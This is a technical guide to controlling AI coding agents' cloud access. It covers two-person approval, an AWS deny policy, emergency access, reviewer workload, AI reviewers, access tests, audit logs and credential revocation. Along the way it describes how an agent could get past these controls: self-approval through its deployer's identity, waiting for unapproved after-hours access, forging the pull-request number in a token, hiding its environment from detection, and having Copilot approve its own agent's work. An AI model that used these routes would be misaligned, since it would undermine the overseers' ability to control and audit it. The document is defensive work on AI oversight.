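Agents can request access through Google's tool under their own identities. If Ana's agent did so, she and the agent would be different principals, so the ban on approving one's own request would probably not stop her from approving the agent's request. The company can prevent this by creating a separate entitlement (Google's term for a rule on who may request what) for each agent and leaving that agent's deployer off the list of approvers.

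### Approving one operation

AWS's multi-party approval is the most exact of the three methods, because the second person approves a single operation. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes the process:

1. Someone attempts a protected operation. If IAM allows it, AWS holds the operation and emails a team of approvers.
2. The approvers see which principal made the request, the operation, the account, the time and any comments.
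3. They vote. The session lasts 24 hours, and anyone who has not replied by then counts as having rejected the request.
4. Once enough of them have approved, AWS checks the requester's IAM permissions again and carries out the operation.

AWS can require two or more approvals for one kind of certificate import, even if the requester already has every IAM permission the import needs (AWS, 2026). AWS enforces this requirement itself, which it does not do for the approval prompts in a coding agent.

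The approvers are not IAM principals, according to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works with IAM*, so comparing identifiers would not reveal that Ana had approved her own agent's request. But AWS requires a team of at least three and a minimum of two approvals, so even if Ana votes, somebody else has to agree. This holds as long as each approver's account belongs to a different person and nobody can vote in another's name. Since February 2026, AWS (2026) has asked for a six-digit code, sent by email, with each vote, because an administrator could otherwise reset an approver's login and vote with it. Administrators also need the team's approval to change its members, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*.

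AWS carries out the operation automatically after the final vote, so little can change between approval and execution. But the first approver may vote twenty hours before the last, and the situation could change in that time. A company should run a trial to see whether approvers get enough detail, such as which certificate the operation would import.

The method covers very few operations. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the certificate import, some operations that control access to specially protected backups, and the linking of approval teams to these resources. Replacing a function's code is not on the list, so Ana's company cannot use multi-party approval for the sales report.

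| Place | Product | What the second person approves | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | GitHub pull requests | A text | Later versions, libraries, the data the code meets |
| Temporary access | Entra Privileged Identity Management, Google Privileged Access Manager | A role for a limited time | Anything the role allows |
| Operation | AWS multi-party approval | One action | The circumstances, for up to 24 hours |

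For the sales report, approval at the merge is the best choice, because Ben can read the actual fix. A company that has to let an agent run commands directly in production could build its own version of the AWS process, with a small service that holds the permission, shows Ben the exact command, and, once he approves, runs only that command. AgentCore's history-dependent policies may help. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, they can require a recorded human approval before a significant action. The company would still have to make sure that the approval came from someone other than Ana.

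### Closing the direct path

None of these approvals helps if Ana's credentials can still change production without one. The company should take that permission out of her everyday role and let only two roles hold it, one for the pipeline and one for emergencies. The security team can enforce this with a service control policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "OnlyPipelineOrEmergency",
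    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "lambda:UpdateFunctionCode",
      "lambda:UpdateFunctionConfiguration",
      "lambda:DeleteFunction"
    ],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:*:111122223333:function:sales-report",
    "Condition": {
      "ArnNotEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalArn": [
          "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/deployment-pipeline",
          "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/production-emergency"
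        ]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

If an agent with Ana's everyday role tries to replace the report's code, AWS now denies the request, whether it comes through a tool server or the shell. The list includes the second action because changing a function's configuration can make the function load different code. A full policy would cover every production function and the databases and storage they use.

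The two exempt roles then need protection. Anyone who can edit the pipeline's instructions or take on its role can change production, and so can anyone who can edit the two roles' trust policies. A repository administrator can also turn off the approval requirement, merge a change and turn the requirement back on. If Ana is an administrator, an agent signed in as her can do the same. Changes to these settings should also need a second person's approval, or be made only by a team that does not write the code.

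### Emergency access

Ana still needs a way to repair production in an emergency. If a company removes her direct access without replacing it, engineers will probably share passwords, as Nash and Poland predicted would happen under rules that stop all work.

Companies usually grant emergency access without prior approval, but record it and review it later. *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, an internal guide to Google's tool at the marketing software company Emarsys, requires a colleague's or manager's sign-off during business hours. During on-call hours, engineers get full access without approval for a limited time, and the company audits it. Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, lets companies choose who may skip approval, but those people have to give a reason.

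Emarsys's arrangement is practical for people, but an agent that could use it would have only to wait until evening. Ana's company could set up its emergency role as follows:

1. Ana has to take on the role deliberately, with a fingerprint. Agents may not take it on or request it.
2. The session lasts at most an hour, in an environment that her agents cannot reach.
3. AWS alerts Ben and the security team as soon as it starts.
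4. On the next working day, Ben compares the log with the reason Ana gave.

An agent can still help during the emergency by reading error messages and suggesting commands, which Ana enters herself. She may paste in a bad command because she is tired, and Ben won't discover it until his review the next day. His review discourages misuse and can limit later damage, but it is not two-person approval.

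The company will need this exception less often if a second engineer is on call and can approve within minutes. It should check that approvers respond. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test requests for this purpose, because teams can become unresponsive as people leave or lose interest.

### The load on reviewers

Ben's approval is useful only if he has time to examine the change. If Ana runs five agents, each agent proposes four changes a day, and each review takes twenty minutes, Ben would spend more than six and a half hours a day on reviews.

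*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests written by AI grew to about 90%. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

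Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the quality of the code did not obviously suffer. The number of changes per developer that undid earlier ones rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. But people undo only the mistakes they notice, and a report that counts some refunds twice could go unnoticed for months. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes waited longer for review. Late in the study, the company kept pace by bypassing human reviewers for some changes, using AI review and automatic approval instead.

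Open-source projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organizations and counted how many pull requests had a formal review by a human other than the author. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without traces of AI. It was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. The rate was lowest among "fleet operators", the contributors who automate most heavily, falling from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%. This suggests that a few prolific people, more than AI use in general, account for much of the unreviewed code.

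In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers describe fatigue and attribute shallow or skipped reviews to the number and size of changes, pressure to produce more, and code authors who take too little care with what their AI has written.

Removing one kind of approval can create more work for the people who handle another. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode in place of most permission prompts submit about 25% more pull requests. The prompts were a weak check, but someone like Ben has to review every extra pull request.

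Ana's company should therefore require Ben's approval only for changes where a mistake would matter, and limit how many unreviewed changes each engineer's agents may have open. Ana should read each change before Ben does and write a short explanation of it. Her agents can then work only as fast as two people can understand what they do, which some companies will consider too slow.

### Whether an AI can be the second party

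Since September 2026, GitHub has let its AI reviewer, Copilot, give pull request approvals that count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the feature as a preview. It is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

The argument for allowing an AI reviewer is strongest if review is meant to find mistakes. An AI reviewer reads every line, does not get tired and answers within minutes. Hyrax, a site for developers, reports that in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier caught far more of them than the testers did, and its detection rate stayed level over long sessions. Wheatley reports that many users think waiting for people defeats the purpose of automation. *Level Up!* reports that StrongDM, an access-control company, goes further and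 instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

Anthropic's result does not settle the matter because each tester, like Ana, was approving commands in their own session rather than reviewing a colleague's finished work.

Two-person approval also protects against a requester who means harm or is too attached to a solution. Ana can revise a rejected change and ask Copilot to review it again as often as she likes. If an AI reviewer wrongly passed 5% of bad changes, and each new version had an independent chance, ten versions would give her a 40% chance of getting one approved. Ben would probably become suspicious by the third version, and unlike an AI, he is accountable for what he approves.

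The reviewer may not be independent of the author. By default, Copilot's coding agent has Copilot code review check its work before it finishes a pull request, and since August 2026 the same reviewer has also been able to review pull requests that the agent wrote (GitHub, 2026). It is unclear from GitHub's announcement of AI approvals whether they count on those pull requests. If they do, and the repository requires only one approval, Ana could ask Copilot for a change that Copilot then approves. A company should test whether this is possible before it turns on AI approvals.

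*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to analyse such arrangements. An agent that cannot read or change anything sensitive may still have the power to approve another agent's access, which Parisel calls gatekeeping. An ordinary permissions review can miss this power. Parisel describes two dangers. In authorization composition, the approving agent can influence the agent whose access it approves, so it could steer that agent and then approve its access. In decision manipulation, the requesting agent can influence its approver. Parisel treats an agent's ability to approve its own access separately, as a failure of separation of duties.

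To find these cases, Parisel draws a graph of which agents can influence which. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly, and if their actions are far enough apart in the company's structure. For two actions on different resources, the distance is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is how many levels below the top of the company's structure their branches meet, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive the resources are. In an example, a requesting agent works in finance, and its approver also reads a policy in engineering. The branches meet one level down and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. This reaches the threshold that the example's security team has chosen, and the analysis reports a possible case of decision manipulation.

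The threshold makes the method a poor fit for code review because two actions on the same resource are at distance zero. If Ana's agent and an AI reviewer both worked only in the report's repository, the distance between them would fall below any positive threshold, even though the agent writes everything the reviewer reads. Parisel leaves interactions at such short distances to other controls. For approvals, a company can drop the threshold and list who can write the material each AI approver reads, which for a code reviewer always includes the requester.

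Google's tool accepts agent identities as approvers, and Google suggests that they check requests against support tickets. If Ana's agent can open tickets, it can write the ticket that the approver looks for. Microsoft does not allow service principals, its identities for programs, to approve requests in Privileged Identity Management. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot's comments are advisory and do not replace the existing approval process.

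Ben also reads what the agent writes, and a plausible explanation could mislead him. But he can check it by asking Ana what she wanted or asking the finance team how refunds should appear, since the agent cannot write their answers.

Under the counting rule, an AI's approval does not increase the number of people counted, however good the AI is at finding errors. A company may still decide that some changes do not need a second person. GitHub's restriction by file makes this fairly easy. Copilot could approve corrections to the sales report's documentation, while any change to the code that adds up the refunds would go to Ben after an AI review.

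## Testing, auditing and withdrawing the agent's access

The report agent now has its own role with four permissions, and its fixes need Ben's approval. These limits depend on policies and settings that people wrote by hand, so the company should try to bypass the limits before relying on them.

### Acceptance tests

Testers should run each forbidden command directly, from the agent's environment and with the agent's credentials. Asking the model to delete a file is a weaker test, because if the model declines, the tester still doesn't know whether AWS would have blocked the deletion.

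| Test | Result to expect | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the report's settings, errors and test refunds, and proposes a fix | Everything works | Live |
| The agent deletes a worthless file in a test account, by every route it has | AWS refuses with an explicit denial | Simulator, then live |
| An agent with Ana's everyday role replaces the report's code | AWS refuses | Simulator, then live with a harmless copy |
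| The agent tries to take on Ana's production role | AWS refuses | Live |
| A sub-agent asks for a permission its parent lacks | AWS or the authorization server refuses | Access Analyzer, then live |
| A trainee asks a shared agent for payments the trainee may not read | The agent cannot retrieve them | Live |
| Ana approves her own agent's change | The change still needs another person | Live |
| An administrator withdraws the agent's access while it is working | Its requests soon fail, and it cannot start a new session | Live |

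The first test matters because a role that allowed nothing would pass most of the others. For the deletion test, the test account needs a copy of the agent's role and the same organization-wide policies as production. Someone with permission to delete the file should then run the same command, in case the agent's attempt failed only because of a typo.

A simulator can evaluate many requests in minutes without risk to any data. Classmethod's *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features* describes a trial in August 2026 with a policy for one stored file. The simulator allowed reading the file and implicitly denied deleting it, because no statement covered deletion. Ana's company should look for an explicit denial from its organization-wide ban instead, because an implicit denial disappears as soon as somebody adds the permission.

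According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, the simulator evaluates the policies on a role, one permissions boundary, service control policies, and any resource-based policy the tester supplies. It does not support resource control policies, and its results can differ from live behaviour when one role assumes another, so AWS recommends checking them against the live environment. Session policies are not among the policy types listed. A tester can paste one in as an ordinary policy and simulate it separately, but a real request needs permission from both the session policy and the role.

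Conditions are the most likely source of a misleading result. The simulator fills in a few facts about the principal, such as its account, and the tester has to supply the rest. The web console does not let the tester supply a fact that appears only in a service control policy. The company's ban on deletions depends on the agent tag, so a console test could miss the ban. The rule that reserves production changes for the pipeline denies every principal whose identifier differs from two listed roles, so if the identifier is missing, the simulator could report that AWS would refuse the pipeline too. The command-line version accepts both the tag and the identifier, so it is the better choice for testing these rules.

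DevToCash's *Build an IAM Right-Sizing Agent* (2026) uses IAM Access Analyzer's `CheckNoNewAccess` to prove that a rewritten policy grants nothing the old one did not. A company could use the same check to compare a sub-agent's policy with its parent's. But the check only compares policies, so it doesn't show whether the sub-agent can read its parent's credentials and use those instead. The live test should therefore start a real sub-agent and try to use the parent's credentials from inside it.

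Neither tool covers the code-review site, so Ana has to approve a real pull request from her agent, in a repository where a merge would do no harm, and check whether the site still requires another reviewer.

One round of tests is not enough. AWS warns that companies often review agents once a year or after an incident, as they do for people, even though an agent's permissions can drift much faster as engineers add tools and change prompts. Ana's company could repeat the tests whenever someone changes the agent's tools, model or policies, and set an alert for policy changes.

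### What the log has to contain

After an incident, an investigator needs to know who asked for the action, which agent carried it out, under what authority, and who approved it. An ordinary CloudTrail entry for an agent on Ana's laptop contains only her session, so the investigator can't reliably determine any of these from it.

Steele's demonstration of December 2026 comes much closer. It relies on AWS's enhanced trusted identity propagation, which copies the facts in the token from Steele's identity service into CloudTrail. In the sample entry, the engineer is Aidan and the coding agent is Amp:

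| What the investigator needs | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | `onBehalfOf.subject` | `aidan`, of type `user` |
| Which agent acted | `transactionContext.IdentityProvider.agent` | `amp` |
| In which conversation | `agent_session`, beside it | The identifier of one Amp thread |
| On which laptop | `device_serial` | The laptop's serial number |
| How the program detected the agent | `agent_evidence` | `env`, for environment variables |
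| Under what authority | `sessionContext.sessionIssuer.arn` | The role `agent-creds-demo` |
| Who vouched for all this | `onBehalfOf.issuer` | Steele's identity service |
| What the agent did | `eventName` | `GetCallerIdentity` |
| Who approved | None | None |

`GetCallerIdentity` is the harmless request that returns the identity of the calling principal. AWS created the session at 11:22:44 and received the request one second later, so the facts about the agent appear in an entry for a request made after sign-in. The entry also has `mfaAuthenticated` set to `false`, which means only that AWS has no record of a second login factor for this session. Aidan may have used one with the identity service.

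The log entry identifies Aidan as the person behind the request but does not contain his instructions. Those are in the Amp thread, so the company has to keep agents' conversations for as long as it keeps its logs. The role's identifier does not show what the role allowed that day, so the investigator also needs a history of the role's policies.

Identifying the approver is harder because CloudTrail records requests to AWS, and Ben gives his approval on the code-hosting site. The identity service sets the contents of the pipeline's token, so Ana's company could have it include the pull request's number and the hash of the approved code. An investigator could then trace the change in production to Ben's approval. The identity service should look up the approval itself, because an agent that could supply the number could supply a false one.

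Steele calls the detection of agents "best-effort" and intends it for improving operations, not for locking laptops down. Apple's attestation proves that an unaltered copy of Steele's program sent the report, but an agent can still hide its environment variables, so the program may have inspected an environment that the agent had prepared.

An auditor should therefore treat an entry containing `amp` as good evidence that an agent was involved, although Aidan might have typed the command himself in a terminal that Amp had opened. An entry that names no agent is only weak evidence that a person acted alone. The problem mostly disappears for a hosted agent with its own role, because no person uses that role.

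A company should also check which of its services record the person, since AWS notes that not all of them log `onBehalfOf`. An older field, the source identity, is a useful second record. When a program requests a session, it can set this field to `ana@example.com`, and CloudTrail then logs the value for most actions, even after the session takes on another role. AWS (2021) introduced the field for this purpose. Nobody can change the source identity once the session has started, whereas a session name can change each time one role takes on another.

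Other products leave different evidence. If an outside provider uses temporary delegated access to work in the company's account, the log entry includes the provider's account number in the `invokedByDelegate` field, according to AWS's *CloudTrail*. Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents can capture the screen just before each action and turn the captures into a video with an AI-written summary, 최 reports. An auditor should rely on the video rather than the summary, which may contain errors.

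Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes an "Is Agent" filter for sign-in logs. The filter partly makes up for audit logs that do not distinguish agents by default, but it shows only sign-ins, not what the agent did afterwards.

These records are of little use if the agent can edit them, so the company should store them in a separate account where neither agents nor their deployers can write or delete anything.

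### What happens to live credentials

Suppose Ben notices at 10:10 that the report agent is behaving strangely, and an administrator stops it from getting new credentials. The agent still holds a token that AWS issued at 10:00. If nobody does anything else, that token keeps working until it expires:

| | 15-minute token | 1-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Time left at 10:10 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
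| Average time left, if the withdrawal comes at a random moment | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Longest possible time left | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Requests in the longest case, at ten a second | 9,000 | 36,000 |

The averages assume that the agent renews its token only when the old one expires. If it renewed halfway through each token's life, they would rise to 11.25 and 45 minutes, because the newest token would always have at least half its life left. According to AWS, role sessions last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. 林 reports that the certificates in AWS's new preview last 12 hours by default, so waiting for one to expire would take six hours on average.

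Even with a 15-minute token, an agent has time for a hundred deletions like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. The token's lifetime also doesn't matter until someone notices a problem, because the agent keeps renewing it.

The company can do better than wait. AWS checks permissions at every request, so a new denial also stops credentials that it has already issued. If a token has lifetime L and age t, and the denial takes d to reach AWS's systems, the remaining exposure is

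min(L − t, d)

AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a policy change may take a few minutes to take effect. If d is three minutes, Ben's company would be exposed for three minutes with either token. Short lifetimes are therefore most useful when nobody is available to add a denial, or when the credential is for an outside service that cannot cancel it.

The administrator should add an explicit denial instead of just deleting permissions from the role. A resource-based policy may still grant the agent access, and only an explicit denial overrides that policy.

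The "Revoke active sessions" button in AWS's console attaches a policy to the role that denies everything to sessions that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. Later sessions work normally. An agent that can still take on the role would therefore regain access about half a minute later by starting a new session, so the administrator has to block new sessions first.

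The button also cuts off everyone else using the role, so on a shared production role it could lock out engineers in the middle of a repair. If the agent runs several people's tasks under one role, a denial can instead match one session name or one person's source identity. The source identity is safer because it stays the same after a change of role.

At many companies, engineers sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's login service for staff, and administrators cannot edit the roles it creates. The procedure in AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* relies on a deny-all policy that the company has already placed in a service control policy and can apply to a particular person. This policy should be in place before Ana starts her first agent, because a company without it will lose time during an incident.

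For the report agent, the whole withdrawal could go like this:

1. Stop the running agent and any scheduled runs.
2. Remove AgentCore from the role's trust policy, so that the agent cannot get a new session.
3. Revoke the role's active sessions.
4. Disable the agent's account on the code-hosting site and cancel its tokens for other services. This includes any OAuth connection to the AWS MCP Server, for which AWS now offers a way to revoke tokens, according to thenote.app's *OAuth support for the AWS MCP Server*.
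5. Search the log for other roles the agent took on, keys it created and functions whose code it changed. These keep working after the agent has stopped.

### Measured delays

The time a provider takes to stop accepting a deleted credential varies widely, and the provider's message about the deletion may be wrong. Google's console displays a message that a deleted API key can no longer make requests. Leon tested this claim for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials over two days, the testers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes.

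The keys kept working for between almost 8 and almost 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. A typical deleted key therefore worked for longer than an unrevoked 15-minute token. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another, so a single refused request does not prove that a key has stopped working. Google closed the report without a fix, regarding the delay as a known property of the system.

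The delay is much shorter for the credentials a Google Cloud agent is more likely to use. Leon found that service account keys stopped working after about 5 seconds, and a newer type of key for Google's Gemini models after about a minute. He also cites earlier research that found a 4-second delay for AWS access keys. Even 4 seconds was long enough for someone holding a deleted key to create new credentials with it, so the search for new keys comes after the revocation.

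Ana's company can measure its own delay with the same method. In the test account, the agent reads a harmless file once a second while an administrator withdraws its access, and the log shows when the last request succeeded. Repeating the test a few times from different regions would give the company a figure for d for its incident plan.

### When the deployer moves or leaves

If Ana leaves, an agent on her laptop that uses her login loses most of its access once the company disables her account and her last credentials expire. Secrets that do not depend on her login, such as the `migration` password, keep working until someone changes them. The hosted agent has its own role, so it keeps its access and continues its nightly checks, with nobody to read its alerts or decide whether the company still needs it.

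A change of job is easier to miss, because Ana's account stays active. Suppose she moves to marketing and the company removes her engineering permissions. An agent working for her under delegation loses those permissions too when it next needs a new token, because it can use only the permissions that both she and it have. Scheduled runs have no user, so her move does not affect them.

In Microsoft Entra, an agent's sponsor decides whether to keep it and what access it should have, while a separate owner manages its credentials and settings, according to Microsoft. When a sponsor leaves the organization, Entra automatically transfers sponsorship to their manager. Administrators can also set up workflows that email the manager and any cosponsors when a sponsor moves or leaves. Without these workflows, the transfer happens without notification, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows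 for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*.

An automatic transfer keeps the record complete, but the manager may not know what the agent does. It would be safer to suspend the agent until the new owner has confirmed its purpose and reviewed its permissions. If customers depend on the agent, the company could remove only its ability to make changes during that time.

The transfer also affects who can approve the agent's fixes. The approval rule counts people instead of identities, so if Ben becomes the accountable person for the report agent, his approval of a fix from one of its scheduled runs no longer adds a second person. The team then needs another reviewer, which a team of two doesn't have.

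On AWS, Ana's company recorded her as the accountable person in its own register, which does not change when she leaves. HR's offboarding procedure should therefore include a search for every agent in her name, and her handover notes should cover those agents like any other system she ran.

### Agents nobody registered

A register lists only the agents that someone has entered in it. In a survey described by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 82% of respondents said that in the past year they had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow that their security or IT staff had not known about. The figure depends on what respondents remembered and what they counted as an agent. It does not measure how many such agents a typical company has or what they can do.

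A company can get a more useful number from its own systems by comparing the register with what is actually there:

- **Roles.** List every role that an agent-hosting service may take on, and look for those without an agent tag or an accountable person.
- **Tool servers.** Search CloudTrail for the address of the AWS MCP Server, with data events turned on, and note whose sessions appear.
- **Connected applications.** List the applications that engineers have authorized on the code-hosting site and in the company's login system.
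- **Laptops.** If the company uses a tool like Steele's, count the different values of `agent` for each engineer.

Each search misses some agents. Microsoft's "Is Agent" filter finds agents that have an agent identity, so it probably won't find one that signs in as an ordinary program or as a person. An agent that uses Ana's credentials in a shell, on a laptop without detection software, leaves almost nothing to find. Keeping dangerous permissions out of engineers' everyday roles can limit the harm from such agents even if the company never finds them.

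When the company finds an unknown agent, it should first identify which person's or program's credentials the agent uses, then ask that person or the program's owner about it. Deleting the agent immediately could stop something that customers rely on. If nobody claims it, an administrator can block it from making changes, wait for complaints and, if none come, withdraw the rest of its access. The wait should be long enough to cover monthly and quarterly jobs.

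Engineers who run unregistered agents often do so because registration is slow. If Ana reports her unregistered agent and loses access to it for three weeks, she probably won't report the next one. A company that can give a new agent a narrow role within an hour will have fewer unregistered agents to find.
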